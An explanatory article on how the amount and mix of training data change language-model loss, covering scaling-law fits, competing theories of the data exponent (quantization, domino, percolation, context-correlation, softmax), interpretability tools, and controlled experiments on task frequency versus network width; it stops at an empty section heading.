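# How training data changes language model performance, and what interpretability methods reveal about why

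## Loss, training data and the parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train a model on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that came next. Training on more text usually improves the model's scores on most tests, but it lowers them on a few and leaves others unchanged.

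Someone who sees only a model's outputs can record these changes but cannot explain them. A model that starts to answer 48 times 7 correctly may have memorised the line "48 × 7 = 336" or learned a procedure for multiplying, and its answer to that one question would be the same either way. Interpretability researchers try to distinguish such cases by examining the network's parameters and internal activity, and some trace what they find back to the text that produced it.

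### Tokens and loss

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are common whole words, fragments of less common words, and punctuation marks. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the only task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is the average penalty for those predictions, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the calculation, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results over the T tokens predicted.

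$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

In an invented example, a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The penalties are 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.84. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, its penalty falls to 2.30 and the loss to 2.61. Some publications instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, and here it falls from about 17 to about 14.

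In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats pretraining as training a compressor. The two are equivalent because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store that text using the model.

The loss can fall without changing any of the model's answers. If "coffee" had a probability of 0.30 both before and after, it is still the most likely way to finish the sentence, even though "chocolate" has become twice as likely. A test score can therefore stay the same for a long time while the loss falls, or jump when the loss has barely changed.

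### The scaling formula

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, a regularity that Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts among the most important empirical results in deep learning. The usual formula is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will continue. The term with N is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. The term with D is the extra loss due to limited training text, and it gives the data-scaling law when N is fixed.

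The exponent b sets how quickly the data term shrinks as the training data grows. If b is 0.5, ten times the data multiplies the term by 10^(−0.5), which cuts it to about 32% of its original value. Another tenfold increase cuts it to 10% of the original.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated realistic constants in *Chinchilla scaling* by refitting the formula to results from the best-known study of this kind, in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models. The refit gave L₀ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that gave the study its nickname, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075, on top of a floor of 1.817 that neither a larger model nor more data can lower. Ten times as much text would cut the data term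 to 43% of its value, but the total loss would fall only about 2%, from 1.974 to 1.931.

Fitted exponents differ between studies, and sometimes between two fits to the same runs. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained a higher value of b than Hoffmann's team had published. They also found that the original curve fitted the data poorly, and that its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of observations. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small two-layer models on web text and got a data exponent of about 0.5.

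Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers fit the curves. A power law with a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the floor is subtracted, although Weng gives the common description of the scaling law as a straight line. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor, L₀, can make an exponent look less than half its proper size. The same thing happens when researchers plot loss against computing power. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.05 for nearly all fits without a floor, compared with about 0.154 for the part of Chinchilla's loss above the floor. Older fits are also often hard to check, because *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that the papers often underreport the details needed to reproduce their fits.

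Barkeshli and colleagues would rather drop the two-variable formula because it often fits worse than a small neural network trained to interpolate the losses, and because they see little theoretical support for it. Whatever its constants, the formula has a single loss, L, and a single amount of data, D, and none of its variables represents what the text is about.

### What the average hides

Average loss can fall even as a model becomes distinctly worse at one kind of text. For example, a test set might be nine-tenths prose and one-tenth computer code. If further training on prose lowers the loss on prose from 3.0 to 2.8 but raises the loss on code from 1.5 to 1.8, the average still falls from 2.85 to 2.70. Learning a rare fact barely changes the average. If one test token in a million depends on the fact, and the loss on that token drops from 10 to 0, the average falls by 0.00001.

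In November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models, which have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that all the losses were measured on one fixed set of held-out text (text kept out of training) from OpenAI's own codebase. The figures therefore show that the models' predictions of OpenAI's code have been improving faster. The acceleration may well extend to other text, but these measurements don't show whether it does.

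*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and that OpenAI's models have not all used the same one. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens produces fewer of them, and each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

### What "more data" can mean

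Giving a model "more data" can mean adding new documents, making more passes over the same documents, or changing the mixture while keeping the total fixed, for example by including more code and less news.

The standard scaling formula describes the effect of adding distinct text, because the usual experiments, including those of Barkeshli and colleagues, run through the training set once. Extra passes increase the number of tokens processed without adding new documents, and they can do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures how much repeated samples increase loss on held-out text, and fits the increase with a curve that rises to a peak at some number of repeats and then falls. D also does not reflect changes in the data mixture, which can still matter a good deal. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from mundane work such as deciding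 how much code to include.

In practice, adding training data usually changes several things at once. Ten times as much web text contains very roughly ten times as many mentions of any given fact, so a model trained on it is exposed to both a wider range of documents and more mentions of that fact. For a model of fixed size, the computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed (about 6ND arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens), and ten times the tokens usually means many more parameter updates.

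Comparing released models is an even worse guide to the effect of data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's article, show how much benchmark scores can diverge from pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on a composite of many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years. A difference between two released models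 therefore does not reflect data alone, and isolating the effect of data requires holding everything else fixed.

### The parts of a model

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a design with a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every position, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ like this, leaving out some rescaling:

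$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h is the residual stream, and h′ is the stream after the layer's attention output is added. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a prediction.

Each attention layer has several heads, which carry information from one position to another. At the current position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position so far. Closer matches get larger weights. The head then uses these weights to mix the value vectors, one from each position, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and shrinks the result back to the original size. Much factual recall seems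 to happen in MLP layers.

The best-known mechanism built from these parts is the induction head, which predicts B after a text of the form A B … A. For example, a text might mention "Orla Finch" and, a page later, "Orla" again. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the stream at "Finch" also contains the information "preceded by Orla". At the second "Orla", the query of the induction head, which is in a later layer, matches that record, and the head copies "Finch" forward as the prediction.

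The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training text. It is therefore a source of in-context learning, which means using earlier text in the prompt to predict better without changing the parameters. Models learn this procedure partway through training. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

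Researchers use circuits to describe what a model computes and features to describe what it represents. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or about a legal dispute. Barez and colleagues also count other geometric shapes as features. They ask that a feature's activity predict the presence of the property, and that changing this activity change the model's behaviour accordingly.

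Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other, so activity of strength 1 along one direction reads as −0.5 along each of the others. This interference does little harm if the three features seldom occur together and a later step discards negative readings. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles than it has dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues insist, and neurons with several meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature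 to have its own.

### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher records a model's internal activity on many sentences and trains a small classifier to predict a property of each sentence from that activity, such as whether the subject is plural. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains that information, though the model may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing or replacing the component's output and measuring how the predictions change. Without its induction heads, a model should give "Finch" a much lower probability after the second "Orla". If the predictions don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may have compensated for the ablation.

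Both methods require some idea of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs less. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions φᵢ and describes the activity h at each token as a sum of a few of them, with strengths αᵢ. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\alpha_i|$$

where the first part penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once; λ sets the balance. The researcher then reads the passages on which a direction is most active and gives it a name. The name can mislead. Barez and colleagues caution that many features found in this way may have no causal role, and a second autoencoder trained from a different random start will find a partly different list.

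That instability makes it hard to compare two checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. If a feature is missing from the later checkpoint's list, the model may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have failed to find it. A crosscoder partly solves this problem. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both checkpoints at once, with a single list of features and a separate direction for each feature in each checkpoint. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the earlier checkpoint and a substantial length in the later one, the training in between may have created the feature.

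Linking such a finding to the training text takes further evidence, and different kinds of evidence support different claims. A theory shows what would follow if text had a certain structure. Researchers can establish a cause by controlling how often a task appears in the training data, though mostly in small models. Checkpoints show the order of events, and counts of phrases in a corpus show correlations. Influence functions estimate which documents affected an answer, and retraining without those documents tests the estimate. Measuring how a model's internal structure responds to a slight shift in the data links the data to the structure, but only for small shifts. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show where it changed, but not which examples caused the change. A correct forecast made from the data alone, before any training, is strong evidence because it could have been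 clearly wrong.

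## Theories of why loss falls as data grows

The scaling formula doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law instead of, for example, dropping in a few large steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that losses this predictable probably have a simple explanation, which nobody has yet found.

Most candidate theories start from the uneven frequency of words. A few words are very common and many are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k. If the things a model has to learn are distributed similarly, more text would mostly add examples of rarer and rarer ones.

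### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers. A model has either learned a given piece or not. (The name has nothing to do with the more common meaning of quantization, which is storing parameters with fewer bits.)

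Rank these skills from most to least used, and let p_k be the share of tokens whose prediction depends on skill k. The model assumes that the shares follow a power law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+a)}, \qquad a > 0$$

It also assumes that each token depends on a single skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount. After the n most used skills, the reducible loss comes only from tokens that need the others. Their total share is approximately an integral:

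$$L_n - L_0 \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; c\int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk \;\propto\; n^{-a}$$

Now suppose that a model needs some fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any skill. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the rarest skill it can teach is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Solving for n and putting the result into the loss gives the data-scaling law:

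$$n \propto D^{1/(1+a)}, \qquad L - L_0 \;\propto\; D^{-a/(1+a)}$$

If a is 0.5, a model trained on ten times the data learns 10^(1/1.5) = 4.6 times as many skills, and its reducible loss falls to 46% of what it was. If it learned 100 skills before, it would now learn 464. Skill 464 is ten times rarer than skill 100, so the larger training set contains as many examples of it as the smaller one did of skill 100. The share of tokens that depend on an unlearned skill falls from 7.64% to 3.55%.

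The same assumptions also apply to model size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the loss falls as N^(−a), so a is the size exponent in the scaling formula. The data exponent b is then a/(1+a), which is always smaller than a. Large language models see most of their text only once, so the number of parameter updates may limit them, rather than a shortage of examples. In that case b stays the same if the number of updates needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up.

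Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built to satisfy it. Each input was a string of bits that identified one of 500 subtasks, and the answer was whether the sum of three other bits, a different set for each subtask, was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned most subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents matched the predictions less closely. In single-pass training, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than their rarity implied.

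### Looking for the skills in a real model

Nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues tried to find them from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token measures how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. If a model uses the same parameters in the same way for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions.

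"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" studied the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open models, with 19 million parameters outside its token embeddings. It used 10,000 tokens of held-out text that the model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out those the model could have copied from earlier in the passage, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the 400 groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing numbered sequences, and the correct tokens were various numbers. In most groups the correct token was always the same, but there was usually also a common reason for predicting it.

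The sizes of the groups gave a weak test of the power law. Across six Pythia models, loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083 (a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend), so group size should have fallen with rank at a slope of −1.083. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty that Michaud and colleagues put at 0.2 or more. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to data exponents from 0.04 to 0.31, a range too wide to support a strong conclusion. On the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

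The method also assumes that each token depends on one skill, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to most tokens drawing on many skills. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

### Skills that wait for one another

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so the time needed to learn a skill depends only on how often that skill appears in the data. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned two subtasks, one ten times as common as the other. Under that assumption, the rare subtask should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network made little progress on it until it had learned the common one.

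Liu and colleagues trace this domino effect to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the skills, and each skill progresses at its own rate. An optimizer could instead use only the sign of each component of the total gradient and move every parameter by the same amount. As long as the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes no progress. Once the common skill is learned, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill can progress at full speed. Adam, the optimizer used in that experiment and a standard choice for language models, behaves somewhere between these two optimizers.

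In the extreme case, called the domino model, every skill takes the same time to learn once its turn comes. The number of skills learned in a single pass is then proportional to D, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a). With a = 0.5, ten times the data would cut this loss to 32% of its original value, compared with 46% in the quantization model. Skills can also be learned in sequence because one is built out of another. This produces similar staggered curves, so the order of learning alone is not enough to tell whether two skills compete or depend on each other.

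The two models predict different relations between the exponents for size and data, which Chinchilla's published losses can test. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit has a size exponent of 0.348. From that, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.258 and the domino model predicts 0.348. The refit's data exponent is 0.366, which favours the domino model. But Hoffmann's team originally published exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data from the same runs, and 0.28 is closer to the quantization model's prediction of 0.25. Which theory the data support therefore depends on how researchers fit the curve. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500 subtasks with various Adam settings, the best settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions.

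### Where a power law in the data could come from

A power law in the loss is less surprising if the theory already assumes that the frequencies of skills follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive these frequencies from something more basic. He pictures all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid, and links two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Each cluster of connected points is a subtask.

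If the links are random, the cluster sizes follow from percolation theory, the mathematics of how such clusters form. Clusters stay small when there are few links, and one giant cluster covers most of the grid when there are many. At the threshold between these cases, the sizes follow a power law, and in six or more dimensions the cluster of rank k has a size proportional to k^(−2). This corresponds to a = 1 in the quantization model, which gives a data exponent of 0.5 for a learner that fits each cluster efficiently.

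Above the threshold, there is effectively one big task, and more data helps the model approximate a single smooth function more closely. The exponent then depends on the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary. This explanation is older than Brill's model, which includes it as a special case.

Brill's predictions matched simulations, but those simulations used a nearest-neighbour learner on artificial clusters, not a neural network on text. The theory also does not require real data to sit at the threshold. Brill suggests that people select datasets that are worth learning from, since data well below the threshold are close to random and data well above it are very slow to learn. He reads the gap between the predicted exponent of 0.5 and Chinchilla's 0.28 or 0.37 as a sign that language models could use data more efficiently, but it could equally mean that text does not have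 the structure the theory assumes.

### Predicting the exponent from two properties of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose that loss falls because more data lets a model use words further back in the text. Their theory does not rely on the idea of skills.

The argument needs two measurements. One is the entropy H_n, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the n previous tokens. It falls towards a limit as n grows, because a longer context never makes the next token harder to predict. The other is the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart. To measure it, Cagnetta and colleagues make a table of how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than it would by chance, and take the table's largest singular value, which captures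 its strongest pattern. They assume that both quantities decay as power laws:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}, \qquad \lVert C(n)\rVert \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A finite training set gives only a noisy estimate of these correlations, with errors that shrink as D^(−1/2). A model can detect the correlation at distance n only when n^(−β) is larger than this noise. The greatest usable distance, n*, therefore grows with the data, and if the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the remaining loss is set by the entropy at n*:

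$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}, \qquad L - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The data exponent is then γ/(2β), with no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this prediction on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on training sets of increasing size from each.

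| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy decay, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation decay, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, longest fit (12 points and 8 points) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, the predicted exponent implies that a model trained on ten times as much text can use context 3.7 times as long, and that its reducible loss falls to 65% of its previous value.

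The theory also predicts that loss curves for different context lengths n will coincide when the data axis is rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss axis by n^γ. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted these curves, which looked quite different before rescaling but fell almost on top of one another afterward. This is less likely to happen by luck than a match in one slope. One exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β around 0.65 instead of the measured 0.88, although its overall exponent still agreed with the prediction.

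Although the prediction has no free parameters, it depends on a trained model as well as the text. There are too many possible contexts to count directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from the model's losses. The estimate is similar for several architectures, which supports their claim that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central value is based on only three context lengths. The measured exponent for TinyStories also falls as the fit includes larger training sets, until its range barely touches the predicted one. The theory does predict a departure once the usable distance approaches the length of the model's context window.

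In all these experiments the usable distance was at most a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, so it is unknown whether the argument holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The exponents are also hard to compare with Chinchilla's, because Cagnetta and colleagues describe fitting straight lines to the loss on logarithmic axes and do not mention subtracting a floor. Fitting without subtracting it can make an exponent look much too small.

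### Superposition explains width, not data

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose a mechanism that concerns a model's width, m, which is the number of dimensions in its residual stream. The mechanism is easy to mistake for a theory of data, but they state that they did not study how loss scales with dataset size.

In one study, researchers trained a small network to compress many features into m dimensions and then recover them, adjusting an optimizer setting to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the dropped features, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the quantization model.

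With strong superposition, the network kept all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width, m, halved the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, including ones that did not follow a power law. The exponent relating loss to width depended on the frequencies only when they were very uneven.

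In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps between the output directions of different tokens also fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Depth usually grows with width in these families, so the fit can't show that interference accounts for the whole improvement. If the explanation is right, it applies to the model-size term, A/N^a, and doesn't explain the data term, B/D^b. It would still weaken the quantization model's account of why larger models have lower loss, because a larger network could improve by storing the same features with less interference instead of learning new ones.

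### Which part of the loss follows the power law

These theories try to explain the loss as a whole, but Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, argue that only one part of it follows a power law. (Cross-entropy is the technical name for the loss.) They start from the rank of the correct token in the model's list of candidates. Suppose the correct token comes top 70% of the time, second 20% and third 10%. The entropy of those frequencies, here 0.80, is what they call error-entropy, and it is zero if the correct token always has the same rank. The full loss is

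$$L = \text{error-entropy} + \text{self-alignment} - \text{confidence}$$

Self-alignment is the mismatch between how often the correct token lands at each rank and the probability the model typically gives to correct tokens at that rank. Confidence reflects the overall size of those probabilities.

Across 32 models and three kinds of text, error-entropy fell steadily with model size, while the other two terms showed no consistent trend. However, a power law fit error-entropy only modestly better than it fit total loss. With all models pooled, it accounted for 86% of the variation in error-entropy and 84% of the variation in total loss on Wikipedia text, compared with 90% and 87% on web text and 72% and 67% on code.

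Yan and colleagues use this to explain why loss falls more slowly than a pure power law in very large models, where error-entropy makes up a smaller share of the total. However, their fits omit the irreducible loss L₀, which would bend the curve in the same direction. They also compared models of different sizes rather than different amounts of training data, so the result doesn't show which part of the loss is responsible for the data-scaling law.

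### Several mechanisms, one curve

The theories above that deal with data trace the exponent to some property of the data, but a newer group of theories does not. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) studies the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities or attention weights. When a softmax must put nearly all its weight on one option, its gradients shrink as it gets closer to doing so, which slows learning. In toy models, a single such softmax layer was enough to make the loss fall as a power law with an exponent of 1/3, even without a power law in the data. The power law is in training time, which grows in step with the amount of data when the model sees each example only once.

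*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalises this into a hypothesis that the exponents are fixed and that changes to the data or architecture alter only the coefficients, such as B. Some independent evidence supports the idea that loss can follow a power law without one in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that Barkeshli's team observed power-law losses on random walks over graphs, which had no explicit power-law structure.

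| Mechanism | Effect of more data | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | rarer skills get enough examples | a/(1+a) |
| Domino model | more skills get their turn | a |
| Percolation at the threshold | smaller clusters get enough examples | 0.5 |
| Growing context | correlations at longer distances become detectable | γ/(2β) |
| Peaked softmax | probabilities sharpen slowly | 1/3 |

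A good fit to the loss curve can't identify the mechanism, because different theories can produce the same exponent. A measured exponent of 1/3 would fit the softmax mechanism, the quantization model with a = 0.5, and the domino model with a = 1/3. Since nobody knows a for real text, the quantization and domino models can each match almost any exponent below 1. Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.5 on web text, which percolation predicts, but the quantization model also gives 0.5 when a = 1. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of over-constrained fits.

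The theories predict different effects from changing the data. If skills matter, making rare ones more common should change the exponent, whereas under the universality hypothesis it should change only the coefficient. The exponents varied with the frequencies of the 500 artificial subtasks, but small networks answering odd-or-even questions may be a poor guide to language. The two collections of real text also gave different exponents over the first five points, 0.177 to 0.195 for the stories and 0.132 to 0.155 for Wikipedia. This is weaker evidence against a fixed exponent than it seems, because a difference in irreducible loss could produce the same gap if the fits left that loss out.

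Breaking the loss down by token can also distinguish other pairs of theories. If more data helps models use longer context, the later gains should come mainly from tokens that depend on distant words. If it helps them learn more discrete skills, the loss on a token that needs only one skill should drop at a particular amount of data, however far back the relevant words are. Michaud and colleagues found single tokens whose loss dropped sharply at one model size, but with only one training run per size they could not rule out chance.

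## Experiments that control how often a task or fact appears

Researchers usually don't know how often a skill comes up in ordinary text, and they can rarely change that frequency without changing other things too. Some therefore write part or all of the training data themselves, so that they know how often each task appears and how hard it is. They can then train models on datasets that differ in only one of these respects. If the models perform differently, and the difference holds across repeated runs, the change in the data caused it.

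### Limits of data and limits of size

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, used this design to study why large models learn things that small ones don't. A small model may simply need more examples. Or it may never learn the task from that mixture of data, however long it trains. The scaling formula distinguishes these cases, because with unlimited data its data term vanishes and a model with N parameters reaches a loss of

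$$L_\infty(N) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{a}}$$

If this is lower than a larger model's loss, the small model can catch up by training on more data. Otherwise, it needs more parameters.

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a model with 20 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 after about 16 trillion tokens, more than eleven times Chinchilla's training data. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters would never match it, and one with 5 billion would level off at 2.021. Huang and colleagues treat this kind of argument only as motivation, since a power law fitted to finite training runs may not hold indefinitely. The argument also doesn't show what the small model fails to learn.

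### Which features a small network keeps

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. The input was a list of random numbers, and each task required the network to compute several features of that input, each an independent direction. No two tasks shared a feature. The network first compressed the input into N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output layer for each task computed the answer from those numbers.

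Let π_k be the frequency of task k and λ_{k,j} the strength of its jth feature, meaning how much the loss on that task rises if the network leaves the feature out. The average loss over all tasks then rises by

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. A network of width N has room for N features, so it reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the N features with the highest utilities.

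In an invented example, three tasks each have features of strength 1, 0.25 and 0.1. The table gives their utilities.

| Task | Frequency | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.070 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 0.005 |

A network of width 4 learns all three features of task A and the first feature of task B. It learns nothing about task C, although a network of width 3 could learn C perfectly if C were the only task. Replacing A's third feature with C's first would raise the average loss by 0.02. The network learns C's first feature only when its width reaches 6.

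Changing the data can have the same effect as adding width. If C's frequency rises to 0.10 and A's falls to 0.65, C's first feature has a utility of 0.10, which is higher than the 0.065 of A's third feature, so the width-4 network now learns part of task C.

The measured losses on each task closely matched this rule across a range of widths and frequencies. When Huang and colleagues also varied how many features the tasks needed, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did. They then extended the training of six networks from 100,000 to 1 million steps, with fresh examples at every step. Performance on tasks that did not fit within a network's width stayed about as bad as guessing the average answer and showed no sign of improving, so network size was the limit for those tasks.

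The cut-off is sharp partly because the setup is artificial. These networks are linear and every feature is active in every input, so they gain nothing from superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore's small network used superposition to keep all its features, with some interference. A language model might therefore represent a rare feature poorly where the utility rule predicts that it would drop the feature entirely.

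### Interference between tasks

The utility rule describes the best possible network of a given width. During training, a network must also retain what it learns about a rare task until that task appears again, while updates for common tasks keep changing the same parameters.

Huang and colleagues work this out for a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron is a direction that can point towards the common task, towards the rare one, or somewhere in between. Let θ be its angle away from the common task. An update on the rare task increases θ, and each update on the common task shrinks it again. After G common updates in a row, a small angle θ₀ becomes roughly

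$$\theta_G \approx \theta_0\, e^{-2\eta G}$$

where η is the step size. If η is 0.01, the neuron retains 82% of the rare-task signal after 10 common updates but only 14% after 100. With two neurons, one can specialise in each task.

In wider networks, the common tasks also cause less disturbance. A task changes the network only through the part of it that the network hasn't yet fitted. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update for the common tasks, G_F, can be no larger than

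$$\lVert G_F \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta_F}$$

where μ₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, and δ_F is the total utility of the common features that the network does not yet represent. Cutting δ_F to a quarter halves this upper limit. A wide network can fit nearly all of the common features, after which their updates are weak and leave the rare ones mostly alone. A rare feature survives if its utility is higher than that of the weakest common feature that would otherwise take its place.

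To test this directly, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for a number of steps, then inserted all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. With gaps of up to 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the task after each insertion but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve with later insertions. By the end of training, longer gaps had reduced the rare-task signal at every width, but far more steeply in narrow networks.

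Bunching the examples also reduces the number of updates that include the rare task, so the final scores alone wouldn't prove that the networks forgot it. The measurements between insertions are better evidence because they show the signal fading.

### New tasks in the pretraining of language models

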